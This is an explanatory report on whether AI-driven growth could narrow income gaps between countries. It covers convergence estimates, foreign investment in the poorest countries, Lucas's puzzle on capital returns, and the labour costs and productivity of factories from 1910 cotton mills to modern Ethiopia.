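# Would AI-driven growth reduce global inequality, and why have firms not moved production to low-income countries?

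## How large is the income gap between countries, and when has it narrowed?

Global inequality is income inequality among all the people of the world, and much of it comes from differences in average income between countries. Those differences widened through most of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, narrowed from the 1990s as Asian economies grew, and have narrowed little since about 2018. Firms contributed to the narrowing by moving factories to places with low wages, above all to China and later to Vietnam and Bangladesh. They have seldom moved factories to low-income countries, which are the World Bank's lowest income group and are mostly in sub-Saharan Africa. Economists disagree about whether growth driven by artificial intelligence (AI) would restart the narrowing or reverse it, and the answer depends partly on why firms have moved so few factories to these countries.

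### Measures of the gap

The size of the gap depends on how one converts currencies. Branko Milanovic's *The three eras of global inequality, 1820–2020* (2024) compares median income in the rich "core" of the world economy with median income in its poor "periphery", excluding China. In 2018 the ratio was more than 8 to 1 at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for price differences between countries, and 22 to 1 at market exchange rates. The PPP ratio is smaller because rent, food and haircuts cost less in poor countries. PPP is the better guide to how people live, but the market rate determines what a firm in Mali pays for a German machine.

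Between-country inequality is the difference in average income between countries. Economists can measure it by counting each country equally, so that Mali weighs as much as India, or by weighting each country's average income by its population. Both methods ignore income differences among people inside each country. Another measure compares the incomes of all the world's people directly. *Global Inequality and Economic Growth* (Garcia Rojas, Yonzan and Lakner, 2025) uses the term "global inequality" only for this last measure, as most researchers do.

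China and India hold about a third of the world's people, so they dominate any population-weighted figure. In the 1990s, population-weighted inequality at PPP was already declining, although the typical poor country was still falling behind. By 2020, China's GDP per head was $17,450 at PPP, above the world average of $15,500. Further growth there still narrows the gap with rich countries, but it widens the gap with India and Africa. Milanovic (2024), in *Keynote Presentation*, identified 2022 as the first year since 1976 in which China's growth added to global inequality.

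Researchers disagree about how much of global inequality lies between countries. One estimate for 2020, reported by the news site Verdict, puts 32% of it between countries and 68% within them, contrary to earlier work by Milanovic. There is less doubt about what has changed the total, and in Milanovic's long series, changes in inequality between countries account for most of the rise and most of the later fall.

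The income gap between two countries can also narrow in relative terms while it widens in absolute terms. The relative gap is the ratio of their incomes per head, and the absolute gap is the difference in dollars. In an invented example, Arden starts with $40,000 per head and grows 2% a year, while Belmar starts with $4,000 and grows 5% a year. After one year, the ratio falls from 10 to about 9.7, but the difference grows from $36,000 to $36,600.

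| Year | Arden | Belmar | Relative gap | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40,000 | $4,000 | 10 to 1 | $36,000 |
| 20 | $59,400 | $10,600 | 5.6 to 1 | $48,800 |
| 48 | $103,500 | $41,600 | 2.5 to 1 | $61,900 |
| 60 | $131,200 | $74,700 | 1.8 to 1 | $56,500 |

The ratio of Arden's income to Belmar's falls from the first year, but the dollar difference keeps growing for 48 years. It starts to shrink only when the ratio drops below 2.5, which is Belmar's growth rate divided by Arden's. Until then, 2% of Arden's income is more money than 5% of Belmar's.

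The world is still in the early rows of that table. By Milanovic's estimates, the average income of the people who were the poorest fifth of humanity in 2008 rose from $408 a year to $727 by 2018. Their income grew by a larger percentage than that of richer people, but their $319 gain was much smaller in dollars, and absolute income differences have grown over the past 30 years. Economists use "convergence" or "catch-up growth" to mean that poorer countries grow faster than richer ones, which shrinks the relative gap.

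### Divergence, then convergence

The income gap between the richest and poorest countries was much smaller around 1800 than it is today. Mali's income per head was about a fifth of Britain's then and is about a twenty-fifth now, according to *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Wladawsky-Berger (2024) gives the same fivefold ratio for Britain and Nepal, the richest and poorest countries in 1820. The differences between whole regions were smaller.

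Then north-western Europe and North America industrialised. Garcia Rojas and colleagues report that between 1820 and 1990 GDP per head grew by more than 1,000% in Western Europe, roughly 300% in Asia and 125% in sub-Saharan Africa. That is at least an elevenfold rise in Western Europe and a little over a twofold rise in sub-Saharan Africa, so the ratio between them grew about fivefold, much like the ratio between Britain and Mali. Africa became richer over the period as a whole, but far more slowly than Western Europe.

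Economists often measure global inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has everything. Milanovic puts the global Gini at 50 in 1820, 62 just before the First World War and 67 to 70 through the second half of the twentieth century. By 2018 it had fallen to 60. Other researchers, using other data, estimate a fall of 4 to 10 points. The gap between India and the United States also widened and then narrowed. Income per head in the United States, measured at purchasing power parity, was 17 times India's in 1950, nearly 30 times in 1990 and 9 times in 2017.

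India and China alone could have produced most of that fall. To test whether poor countries in general were catching up, economists count each country once and check whether those that started poorer grew faster. In *Converging to Convergence*, Kremer, Willis and You (2021) regressed each country's growth over ten years on the logarithm of its initial income. They found divergence of 0.5% a year from 1985 to 1995 and convergence of 0.7% a year from 2005 to 2015.

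At a convergence rate of 0.7% a year, a country with a tenth of another's income tends to grow about 1.6 percentage points a year faster, and the gap between them halves in about a century. The regression measures the gap in logarithms, so halving it means taking the square root of the income ratio, which turns 25 to 1 into 5 to 1. At this average pace, a country in Mali's position would need about a hundred years to return to its 1800 income ratio with Britain.

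The 0.7% estimate comes from Kremer and colleagues, but some later papers, such as Parello and Venturini's *Knowledge gaps, convergence, and growth*, credit it to Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian's *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (2021). Patel and colleagues' estimate, for 124 countries between 2000 and 2019, is slower, at about 0.4% a year, which would halve the gap in about 170 years. The two teams used different periods and dropped different countries. Their estimates are closer than they look, because the standard error on Patel and colleagues' figure is 0.16 percentage points, which puts 0.7% just inside its 95% range. That range also includes 0.12%, at which halving the gap would take more than 500 years.

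Both rates are well below the 2% a year that economists had found earlier among economies with similar schooling and policies, which would halve a gap in about 35 years. Catch-up has also been uneven. Patel and colleagues found that middle-income countries grew fastest, and both teams found that convergence looks stronger without sub-Saharan Africa. Kremer and colleagues found that the poorest quarter of countries, if anything, slowed convergence. Still, by Patel and colleagues' figures, average growth in low-income countries has risen by a little under one percentage point since the early 1990s, with gains among both the best and worst performers. The share of these countries with negative average growth fell from 42% in the 1980s to 16% in the 2000s and 2010s.

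The teams differ somewhat on the cause. Kremer and colleagues attribute the narrowing both to faster growth in poorer countries and to a slowdown in the richest quarter, which had grown fastest in the 1980s and has grown slowest since 2000. Patel and colleagues attribute most of it to faster growth in the developing world. Kremer and colleagues allowed that the episode "certainly could be a blip", perhaps caused by high commodity prices, though the trend remained when they excluded resource-rich countries. Doubts have grown since, and Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian now share them in *We Were Wrong About Convergence* (2026).

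### The stall since 2020

On Milanovic's figures, population-weighted inequality between countries had stopped falling by about 2018. The pandemic pushed it up slightly in 2020, when income per head fell sharply in India and in 41 African countries. World Bank researchers judged this the largest rise in between-country inequality in three decades and noted that the decline had been slowing for five years before it.

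Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, wrote in the foreword to the bank's *Navigating a Cloudy Outlook* that nearly half of developing economies had not narrowed their income gap with the richest economies since 2019. The World Bank (2026) forecast in June that by 2028, developing economies other than China and India would together have gone nearly a decade without narrowing the gap.

Countries' results vary widely within that total. Lee (2026), in *Global Economic Convergence Is Stalling*, tracked income per head at PPP as a share of the American level. China rose from 29.2% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2026, and India from 10.4% in 2016 to 13.6% in 2026. Brazil fell from 30.8% in 2011 to 25.9% in 2019 and has stayed near that level.

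Total growth rates can make the income gap seem to be narrowing faster than it is. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) forecasts 2026 growth of 5.4% in low-income countries and 1.5% in high-income countries, but a good part of the difference reflects fast population growth in the poorest countries. The forecast dates from June and assumed that the worst disruption from the war in the Middle East, which had closed the Strait of Hormuz to oil shipping, would ease in July. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that by October the International Monetary Fund (IMF) was assuming the strait would stay shut until March 2027. IMF economists calculated that 32 economies now produce 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April. The strongest performers sell into the supply chain for AI hardware and depend little on imported energy. Many low-income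 countries are in the opposite position, with higher import bills and weaker currencies.

### How poor countries catch up, and what AI-driven growth means

The standard account of catch-up growth starts from the growth model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956. Capital here means goods that firms make and then use in production, such as machines, buildings, chips and robots. A workshop gains much more from its first machine than from its tenth. If countries have access to the same technology, the marginal product of capital, which is the extra output from one more unit of it, should therefore be higher where capital is scarce. The same investment should then produce more growth in a poor country than in a rich one.

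Know-how adds to this, because copying a method costs less than inventing it. Suppose a woman works on a family plot so small that one more pair of hands adds almost nothing to the harvest. If she takes a job at an imported sewing machine, in a plant whose managers have run such plants elsewhere, her output may rise several times over, even though she is no more skilled than before. Average income rises as more people make the same move, and export earnings pay for more machines. Wages rise once spare labour runs short. Rasmus Andersen, a commenter quoted in the Coefficient Giving essay, gives a similar account of the few countries that reached the frontier. He says low wages got them into export industries, and they reinvested what they earned.

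Catching up this way requires a minimum level of capital. Parello and Venturini modelled know-how as something that travels with capital and that firms must pay a fixed cost to adapt, then tested the idea on 179 economies from 1950 to 2019. Countries with more than roughly a quarter of American capital per worker could use foreign know-how to catch up, while countries below that level mostly could not. If that is right, the poorest countries have the most to gain from copying but are the least able to do it, which fits the finding in both convergence studies that the poorest countries slowed convergence.

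AI-driven growth is growth in output that comes from using AI systems, including the robots they control, in production. AI can make workers more productive. Coefficient Giving gives the example of a chemical plant in Nigeria that cannot find enough engineers but might run well if its staff could ask an AI model questions. AI can also replace workers. Coefficient Giving models this by treating the economy as a long list of tasks, each done by a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. As machines get better and cheaper, they take over more tasks, and growth speeds up because a country can add machines much faster than it can add people.

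AI can raise output by making workers more productive or by doing their jobs, and many systems will do some of each. In a country whose main asset is plentiful, cheap labour, AI that helps a sewing-machine operator or plant technician produce more raises the value of that labour, and could even supply some of the know-how the country lacks. AI that does their jobs competes with them, and may stop other poor countries from catching up the way China and Vietnam began to.

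## How much investment reaches the poorest countries?

Some countries were very poor when they attracted foreign factories. Vietnam was still a low-income country when foreign manufacturers began to arrive in large numbers, as were Bangladesh and Cambodia when they became large clothing exporters. The IMF's *Macroeconomic Developments and Prospects in Low-Income Countries* (2026) follows 13 countries, including Vietnam and India, that have graduated from the fund's cheapest loans. From the mid-2000s to the mid-2010s, they received more foreign direct investment (FDI), which is investment by a firm in a business it controls or substantially influences in another country, relative to GDP than today's borrowers. They also invested more overall. The comparison is rough because some of the 13, such as Angola and Azerbaijan, attract investors with oil.

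Little money reaches today's poorest countries, and a large part of it goes into mines, refineries and power stations.

### Foreign investment in 2025

The countries that the United Nations classes as "least developed" received $43 billion of FDI in 2025, or 2.7% of the world total, according to the *World Investment Report 2026* from UNCTAD, the UN agency for trade and development. The group includes most low-income countries and some slightly richer ones, such as Bangladesh and Cambodia. About 1.2 billion people live in these countries, roughly a seventh of humanity, so they received about $36 per person. South-East Asia received nearly ten times as much per person.

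| | FDI inflow, 2025 | Share of world | Per head (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least developed countries | $43 billion | 2.7% | $36 |
| Africa | $70 billion | 4.3% | $45 |
| South-East Asia | $244 billion | 15.0% | $350 |
| World | $1,624 billion | 100% | $200 |

The per-head figures use rounded populations, and Africa's total includes the $33 billion that went to African least developed countries. Africa received $94 billion in 2024, but a few very large deals raised that figure.

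The least developed countries receive more FDI relative to the size of their economies. The ratios in UNCTAD's *Fact Sheet* (2026) imply that they produce about 1.4% of world output, which is half their share of FDI. Foreign firms invest little there partly because the economies are so small. For catch-up growth, however, investment per person matters more, because a worker's output depends on how much equipment that worker has, and $36 a year buys very little.

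The IMF gives a lower share, under 1% of world FDI, for the 70 countries eligible for its cheapest loans. This is hard to reconcile with UNCTAD's totals, because the 70 include nearly all the least developed countries. The difference may come from how the two organisations treat money that only passes through financial centres, which inflates the world total. UNCTAD leaves out the Caribbean centres.

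Five countries took about half of the $43 billion. The African least developed countries received FDI worth about 4% of GDP and the Asian ones about 1.5%, although the Asian group contains the big clothing exporters. FDI figures understate how much production has moved to countries like Bangladesh, where most garment factories are locally owned and foreign brands buy clothes without owning anything. In Africa, the figures reflect mining more than manufacturing.

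According to UNCTAD's *Regional trends Least developed countries* (2026), foreign firms announced 234 new projects worth $36.3 billion in the least developed countries in 2025. Mining and oil and gas extraction accounted for $7.4 billion, oil refining for $7.7 billion, and energy and gas supply for $7.6 billion. Together, these industries made up 62% of the value but only 34 of the projects. Their share of the value was 53% in 2024 and 75% in 2023. UNCTAD separately counts $27.5 billion in project finance, in which a single project repays its lenders out of its own revenue. Renewable energy took 64% of this amount, and oil, gas, mining and power took another 8%.

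Manufacturing accounts for $14.5 billion in the same data, but all except about $2.1 billion of that is for refineries, chemicals and metals. The remainder, less than $2 per person, covers clothing, food, electronics and most of the other things that low-wage factories make. Firms abandon or delay many of the projects they announce, so actual spending may be even lower.

Outside sectors that governments treat as strategic, such as semiconductors, the value of announced manufacturing projects in least developed countries fell by 65% between 2015–19 and 2021–25, compared with 20% in developing countries as a group and 11% in rich ones. World FDI rose in 2025, but much of the growth in new projects came from data centres, few of which are in the poorest countries.

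Other private capital has not filled the gap. In the IMF's group of 70 countries, foreign lending to private firms fell from more than 2% of GDP in 2013 to nearly zero in 2024.

### Lucas's puzzle

The Solow model implies that capital should earn more where it is scarce, so these small flows are surprising. In *Why Doesn't Capital Flow from Rich to Poor Countries?* (1990), the economist Robert Lucas calculated the gap in returns that the model predicts between the United States and India.

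Suppose output per worker, y, depends on capital per worker, k, through the formula y = A × k^0.4, where A is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. The exponent means that 1% more capital per worker raises output per worker by about 0.4%. In a competitive economy, it also equals the capital share, the fraction of income that goes to owners of capital. Lucas chose 0.4 as an average for the two countries.

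He then took American income per head to be 15 times India's and assumed that both countries had the same A. Differences in capital must then explain the whole income gap. Because output rises with the 0.4 power of capital, an American worker would need about 871 (15^2.5) times as much capital as an Indian worker.

In this model, the marginal product of capital is 0.4 × y/k, where y/k is output per unit of capital. An American worker produces 15 times as much as an Indian worker, with 871 times the capital. An extra unit of capital should therefore produce about 58 times as much in India as in the United States (871/15, or equivalently 15^1.5). If capital earned 10% a year in America, it would earn 580% in India, and an investor would recover the cost of a machine in about nine weeks.

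Investors would not ignore a return like that, so at least one of the assumptions had to be wrong. Lucas first adjusted for skill, using estimates by the economist Anne Krueger to assume that one American worker produced as much as five Indian workers with the same equipment. The income gap per unit of effective labour is then 15/5 = 3, and the ratio of Indian to American returns falls to 3^1.5, or about 5.2. Lucas wrote that this "leaves the original paradox very much alive". If capital earned 10% in the United States, it would earn about 52% in India, and investors would still send their money there.

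Lucas also considered that skilled people may make those around them more productive. With a plausible size for this effect, the ratio drops to 1.04 and the puzzle nearly disappears. But the calculation assumes that none of the benefit crosses borders, which Lucas thought unrealistic.

Lucas's last suggestion was that a local elite or a colonial power might deliberately keep capital out, because scarcity raises the return on the capital they own and keeps wages low. In his model, a monopolist who could borrow abroad would hold the domestic return at 2.5 times the world rate, leaving the country with 22% of the capital and 54% of the income it would have under competition. This could describe some countries at some times. It also predicts high returns on capital in poor countries, and economists have since tried to test whether those returns exist.

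### Measured returns

Caselli and Feyrer (2006), in *The Marginal Product of Capital*, calculated the return on capital in 53 countries without having to guess at skills or technology. If markets are competitive, each unit of capital earns its marginal product, which therefore equals capital's share of income multiplied by output and divided by the capital stock. Economists can estimate all three from national accounts.

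On the usual data, the average return was 27.2% in the 29 countries poorer than Portugal and 11.4% in the 24 others. These figures, like all those in the table below, are before subtracting wear and tear. The gap seems to support the idea that something blocks capital from flowing to poor countries, but Caselli and Feyrer argued that the figures contain two errors.

National accounts usually combine income from farmland, forests and minerals with income from machines and buildings. Part of a cocoa farm's income, for example, is a return on land, which foreign investors cannot add to by shipping in equipment. Farming and mining make up more of the economy in poor countries, so counting income from natural resources as a return on machines and buildings overstates returns most there.

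Machines also cost more in poor countries relative to the price of the goods they make. If a sewing machine costs as much as 2,000 shirts in one country and 1,000 in another, it has to make twice as many shirts in the first country to give its owner the same return.

| Average return on capital | Poorer countries | Richer countries |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27.2% | 11.4% |
| Natural resources removed | 11.9% | 7.5% |
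| Price of machines included | 15.7% | 12.6% |
| Both corrections | 6.9% | 8.4% |

With both corrections, returns are slightly lower in the poorer countries, though the difference is significant only at the 10% level. Caselli and Feyrer estimated how much capital would move if returns became equal everywhere. Capital per worker in the average poorer country would rise by about 275% on the uncorrected figures but fall by about 11% on the corrected ones, so freeing capital to move would not help these countries.

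The sample includes few very poor countries. It leaves out India, the subject of Lucas's example, and includes only seven countries in sub-Saharan Africa, among them South Africa and Mauritius. The correction for natural resources also relies on the World Bank's crude estimates of urban land. Still, the very poor countries in the sample had some of the lowest corrected returns, so there is little sign that a better sample would have reversed the result.

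Newer evidence for low-income countries supports the same conclusion. IMF staff applied Caselli and Feyrer's method to 125 countries, including 29 from the IMF's low-income group, for 1995 to 2023. They found lower returns in the low-income group than in rich countries, and the gap has widened since the early 2000s. They suggest that rich countries invested heavily in digital technology, which can bring increasing returns, while investment in low-income countries stayed in commodities. The gap is wider for public capital, such as roads and power grids, than for private capital.

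*The Return to Capital in Capital-Scarce Countries* uses companies' financial statements and, unlike Caselli and Feyrer, finds higher marginal products where capital is scarce. But investors earn roughly the same inflation-adjusted returns in capital-scarce and capital-abundant countries. The paper suggests that installing capital may cost so much in capital-scarce countries that it uses up the extra output. Investors care about the return after such costs, and on that measure the paper agrees with Caselli and Feyrer.

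### Which poor countries attract capital?

Gourinchas and Jeanne (2007), in *Capital Flows to Developing Countries*, studied 69 developing countries from 1980 to 2000 and found that those with faster productivity growth attracted less foreign capital. This is the opposite of what we would expect if productivity decided where capital earns most.

Gourinchas and Jeanne's leading example is South Korea and Madagascar. Korea invested 32% of its GDP, and its output per worker grew by 5.4% a year. Madagascar invested 2.8%, and its output per worker shrank by 1.3% a year. Yet Korea received almost no net capital from abroad, while Madagascar received 6% of its output each year. Across the 69 countries, those that invested more tended to receive less foreign capital. Their model, which starts from a production function like Solow's, implied that capital should have flowed into Asia and out of Africa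 and Latin America. In fact it flowed into all three, and Africa and Latin America received more than Asia relative to GDP. They called this the allocation puzzle.

They did not find the low total puzzling. Given its productivity, the average developing country was not very short of capital in 1980. Its productivity did not catch up with that of the world's leaders over the next 20 years, so foreigners had little reason to invest there. This is close to Lucas's own view and fits Caselli and Feyrer's numbers.

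The published version of *Capital Flows to Developing Countries* (2013) traced the odd allocation to saving. Fast-growing countries saved enough to finance their own investment and still lend abroad, partly by building up foreign reserves. Korea had profitable projects, but its own savers financed them.

Net capital flows also combine factories, bank loans, government reserves and aid. *Capital Flows to Developing Countries: Is There an Allocation Puzzle?*, from the Bank of Canada, separates out FDI and finds that it goes to faster-growing developing countries, while savings flow out of them. The paper attributes this outflow to households that find it hard to borrow and so build up safe assets, many of them foreign. The FDI result matters more than the net figure for where factories are located. Firms seem to follow growth, so slow growth in much of Africa would help explain why so few have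 gone there.

### Risk

An investor who fears losing a factory will demand a higher return from it. Suppose a safe investment abroad pays 8% a year, and a plant in a poor country has a one-in-ten chance each year of becoming worthless because of war, seizure or default. The plant would have to earn 20% in the years it survives to match the safe investment on average, since 0.9 × 1.20 = 1.08. Such risk could keep capital scarce in poor countries, and its measured return high, for decades.

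Lucas doubted that political risk explained his puzzle. In the colonial era, a British investor in India could enforce a contract under British law, yet far less capital flowed there than Lucas's model implied. If risk were the main thing holding investors back, existing plants in poor countries should earn unusually high returns in ordinary years, but Caselli and Feyrer's corrected returns average 6.9% in poor countries, against 8.4% in rich ones.

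Risk does seem to affect FDI at the margin. IMF staff estimate that when a credit-rating agency raises a low-income country's rating by one notch, FDI increases by 2 to 3% of GDP, which would roughly double the average inflow. The estimate rests on about 20 countries and is significant only at the 10% level. It also does not isolate the effect of risk, because a rating reflects a country's growth prospects and public finances as well as the chance of default.

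Investment risk may explain where savings go better than it explains why firms don't build factories in low-income countries. Benhima (2008) added this risk to the kind of model that Gourinchas and Jeanne used. In the resulting model, people in fast-growing countries invest more at home but also hold safe foreign bonds as insurance. The model accurately predicts which developing countries receive net capital.

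Weak courts, corruption and conflict can also make a plant less productive, for instance when it loses working days or has to pay for guards. This would lower the measured return, so institutions may still matter where that return is low.

### What more money would do

If returns in poor and rich countries are already about equal, then low productivity and costly machines keep capital out of poor countries, and more finance alone would do little to change that. Caselli and Feyrer attribute about half of the differences in capital per worker to skills, technology and other things that make capital more productive, and the other half to the price of machines and how much of the economy depends on land and minerals.

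Under Lucas's formula, money alone achieves little. If a donor doubled the capital stock of a country where capital earns 6.9%, the average for poorer countries, output would rise by only 32% (2^0.4 = 1.32) and the return on capital would fall to about 4.6%. Caselli and Feyrer assume that machines and buildings lose about 6% of their value each year, so new investment would lose money. Local owners would do better to send their savings abroad, and the capital stock would shrink back towards its old level. Caselli and Feyrer expect this to happen with aid in general, with private money flowing out as public money flows in.

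If the country's workers became twice as productive with the same equipment, the return on capital would rise to about 10.5%. Investors would then have a reason to add capital until the return fell back to 6.9%. By then, both capital and output would have doubled.

The case against finance is weaker for some uses of money. Even where the average return on investment is low, a small workshop might earn a great deal from one more machine but be unable to get a loan. The IMF cites research in which large transfers of assets to poor households, or substantial loans to very small firms, help remove such barriers. Aid that pays for schools or a reliable power supply can also raise productivity. But governments have to spend the money well, and the IMF estimates that low-income countries lose about 40% of their public infrastructure spending to inefficiency.

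## Are factory workers in poor countries really cheap to employ?

Low productivity reduces the return on a machine and also raises the labour cost of each unit it produces. A factory owner pays workers by the month, however many shirts they make, so the useful comparison between countries is unit labour cost, which is the wage bill per unit of output, or the wage divided by output per worker.

Suppose a factory in Arden pays each worker $400 a month, and each worker makes 1,000 shirts. A factory in Belmar pays $100, and each worker makes 200 shirts. Labour costs 40 cents a shirt in Arden and 50 cents in Belmar. Belmar's wage is a quarter of Arden's, but each worker makes only a fifth as many shirts, so its labour costs 25% more per shirt. To match Arden's labour cost per shirt, the Belmar factory would have to cut pay to $80 a month or get 250 shirts a month from each worker.

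### Cotton mills around 1910

In 1910, Greek cotton mills were in almost exactly Belmar's position. They paid 28% of the English wage, but each Greek worker tended only 23% as much machinery as an English worker, so the same work cost 22% more in wages than in England. The figures come from *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (Clark, 1987), which used trade reports of the time to compare mills in about 20 countries and regions.

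Cotton is a good test because mills almost everywhere ran similar equipment. British firms supplied most of the machinery outside North America, and often the mechanics who installed it and the managers who ran the mills. In 1895, 27 of Bombay's 55 mill managers were British.

| | Weekly wage | Machinery per worker | Wages for one English worker's share of machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England | $8.80 | 2.97 | $6.04 |
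| England | $5.00 | 2.04 | $5.00 |
| Germany | $3.80 | 1.28 | $6.06 |
| Greece | $1.38 | 0.46 | $6.12 |
| Japan | $0.80 | 0.53 | $3.08 |
| India | $0.78 | 0.50 | $3.18 |
| China | $0.54 | 0.48 | $2.30 |

The machinery column combines looms and spindles, weighted by how many workers each needed in Britain. Wages were 16 times as high in New England as in China, but the wage cost of the same work varied by a factor of less than 3.

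If mills everywhere had needed as few workers as English ones, a Chinese mill could have turned cotton into cloth at 53% of the English cost. It would have earned about 22% a year, compared with 8% in England, and $1 million invested in Shanghai would have become $54 million in 20 years. Nobody earned returns like that, and Britain still accounted for 81% of net world exports of cotton yarn and cloth in 1911. Once Clark accounted for the number of workers mills actually used, China's cost rose to 75% of England's, India's to 91% and Japan's to about the same as England's, while most mills in continental Europe cost more to run than English ones. Those three Asian countries were the only low-wage producers that competed with Britain in open markets.

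Indian and Chinese spindles produced less yarn per hour than English ones, so the mills were not getting more output from each machine, which might have justified using more workers where labour was cheap. Inexperience does not explain much either. Mills in the southern United States were growing almost as fast as China's and hired farm families who had never worked in a factory, yet each of their workers tended more than five times as much machinery as a Chinese worker.

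The best evidence that individual ability did not cause the low efficiency of workers in poor countries' mills comes from migrants. About 28% of the workers in northern US cotton mills were Polish, Portuguese, Greek or Italian, and mills in their home countries used three to six times as many workers per machine as New England mills. In American industry generally, Greek immigrants earned 83% as much as English immigrants after adjusting for age, and Italians earned 98%. This is probably not just because the most energetic people emigrated, since Brazilian mills also hired Portuguese and Italian migrants, and workers in those mills were only about a third as efficient as New England's.

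Clark concluded that something in the local environment, which he called culture, held output per worker down. He reached this mostly by ruling out other explanations, so it is the weakest part of his argument. His direct evidence is that workers in many countries refused to tend more machines. Workers at one Bombay mill told a visitor in the 1920s that taking on more would be unfair when so many men could not find work. That sounds more like a reasonable response to a shortage of jobs than like culture. A shortage of jobs would also fit his observation that the disputes followed the wage level, with Indian weavers resisting a second loom, French weavers a fourth, and British weavers a fifth and sixth.

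### Management in Mumbai's textile plants

Clark ruled out management partly because so many mills had British managers. A century later, Nicholas Bloom and four other economists tested the effect of management in the same city, now called Mumbai. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, summarises the experiment in *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*. The team recruited 17 textile firms with 28 plants. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at each plant and then four months introducing better practices at the plants of 11 firms chosen at random.

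The 38 practices were ordinary ones, such as keeping the floor tidy, recording defects by type and linking pay to performance. Before the consultants came, the plants were so disorganised that 19% of their staff only checked and mended cloth. In the plants that got the full treatment, defects fell by about half, output rose by 9.4%, and productivity rose by 16.6% within a year. The economists estimated that profit rose by about $325,000 a year per plant.

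Firms had passed up this money mostly because they lacked information. Some managers did not believe that measuring defects or machine downtime would raise profits, and many had never heard of the less common practices.

Part of the improvement lasted. David McKenzie, one of the economists, reports in the World Bank's *The Toyota way or Entropy?* that when the team returned eight or nine years later, the treated plants had lost about 40% of their gains in management practices. This usually happened because a new plant manager had arrived. But the treated plants were still well ahead of the others, and their number of looms per employee, a measure close to the one used for the 1910 mills, had kept rising. The team estimated the long-run gain in output per worker at 35%.

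At an unchanged wage, a 35% gain in output per worker cuts unit labour cost by 26%. In the shirt example, Belmar's labour cost would fall from 50 cents a shirt to 37, below Arden's 40. The experiment was small, though, and its firms were among the largest 1% of Indian manufacturers, so smaller firms might gain less or more. Better management would also close only part of the productivity gap with America. India's total factor productivity is about 40% of America's, and a rise of 16.6% would bring it to about 47%.

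### Wages in African factories

Low output per worker would matter less if the poorest countries had the lowest wages, but factory wages in much of Africa are higher than one would expect from average incomes. *Can Africa Be a Manufacturing Destination?* (Ramachandran, Gelb and colleagues, 2017) measures labour cost as annual wages plus benefits, in 2010 dollars, using World Bank surveys of about 5,500 manufacturing firms in 12 African countries and 17 potential competitors elsewhere.

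| | Labour cost per worker | GDP per head | Labour cost ÷ GDP per head | Capital cost per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | $835 | $853 | 1.0 | $1,070 |
| Ethiopia | $909 | $471 | 1.9 | $6,138 |
| Senegal | $1,562 | $775 | 2.0 | $2,422 |
| Tanzania | $1,777 | $1,095 | 1.6 | $5,741 |
| Kenya | $2,118 | $1,117 | 1.9 | $9,775 |

Kenya, Tanzania and Senegal are coastal and fairly stable, so they are among the places where one would expect African manufacturing to take off. Their factory workers cost about twice as much as Bangladesh's, or more, although the countries' average incomes were similar. The surveys are old (Turkey's ran in 2006, 2010 and 2013), so the table describes the period when clothing firms were looking for alternatives to China. Wages have changed since then.

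Ramachandran and colleagues also compared African firms with firms of similar size, skill mix, ownership and equipment in countries at the same income level. Labour cost per worker was roughly 48% higher in Africa for small firms and 73% higher for the largest (0.39 and 0.55 log points). They reported the gaps as 39% and 55%, which are too low because they read log points directly as percentages. Pay also rises more steeply between small and medium-sized firms in Africa than elsewhere, so a successful African firm can expect its labour to become more expensive as it grows.

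Whether this makes African labour expensive depends on the comparison. The median African firm in the sample spent 25% of its value added (sales minus the cost of materials, electricity and fuel) on labour, compared with 35% for the median firm elsewhere. By that measure, African labour was cheaper, even though value added per worker was less than half as high. The premium appears only after adjusting for national income, and it is weaker for unit labour costs than for pay. Relative to value added, the premium in unit labour costs is clear for small and medium-sized firms but uncertain for larger ones. Relative to sales, it is not statistically significant for firms of any size.

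Adjusting labour costs for income makes sense because GDP per head is a rough stand-in for the quality of roads, skills, power supply and government. A country that is weak in these has to attract investors in some other way, most obviously with cheap labour. An investor might therefore find that labour costs per unit of output are fairly close in Dhaka and Dar es Salaam and still choose Dhaka, because Tanzanian wages are not low enough to make up for other costs that are higher there.

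### Training and turnover in Ethiopia

Ethiopia was the main exception. Its workers cost about as much as Bangladesh's, and H&M and other clothing brands were starting to buy or produce there. In the winter of 2016–17, Ramachandran's colleague Christian Meyer surveyed 30 randomly chosen workers at a foreign-owned factory outside Addis Ababa. They earned around $2 a day, which the team estimated was about a quarter of the Chinese labour cost. At that wage, the factory saves on labour only if an Ethiopian worker produces more than a quarter as much as a Chinese worker.

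All 30 workers could read, and more than half had finished secondary school, so a lack of basic education was not the obstacle. But half had received no training, and the median amount of training was half a day. Two-thirds had taken the job planning to stay for a limited time, on average a little over a year. When asked why colleagues left, nearly all blamed low pay, and many complained that pay hardly rose with experience.

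Thirty workers at one factory cannot represent a country, but a larger experiment had similar results. The economists Christopher Blattman and Stefan Dercon worked with Ethiopian firms that had more applicants than jobs and compared applicants who received an offer with those who did not. Many workers quit. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Pros and cons of factory work, in new study from Ethiopia* (2016), workers used the jobs as a temporary safety net between other kinds of work. Applicants who received offers were no better off economically than those who did not. They worked longer hours for lower wages, and serious health problems doubled.

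In *Impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial jobs on youth*, Blattman, Dercon and Franklin (2022) followed the same people for five years, along with another group that had received cash grants to start small businesses. They found almost no remaining differences between the groups in work, income or health. The harm to health seems to have been temporary, and so was the boost to earnings from the grants. If a factory job brings no lasting gain, a worker loses little by quitting.

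When workers quit, the factory's labour costs rise because their replacements take time to reach full speed. Suppose a new machinist works at half speed for three months and at full speed after that. Average output is 75% of full speed if the average machinist stays six months, and 96% if she stays three years. At the same wage and with equally able workers, the factory with the higher turnover has a 28% higher unit labour cost.

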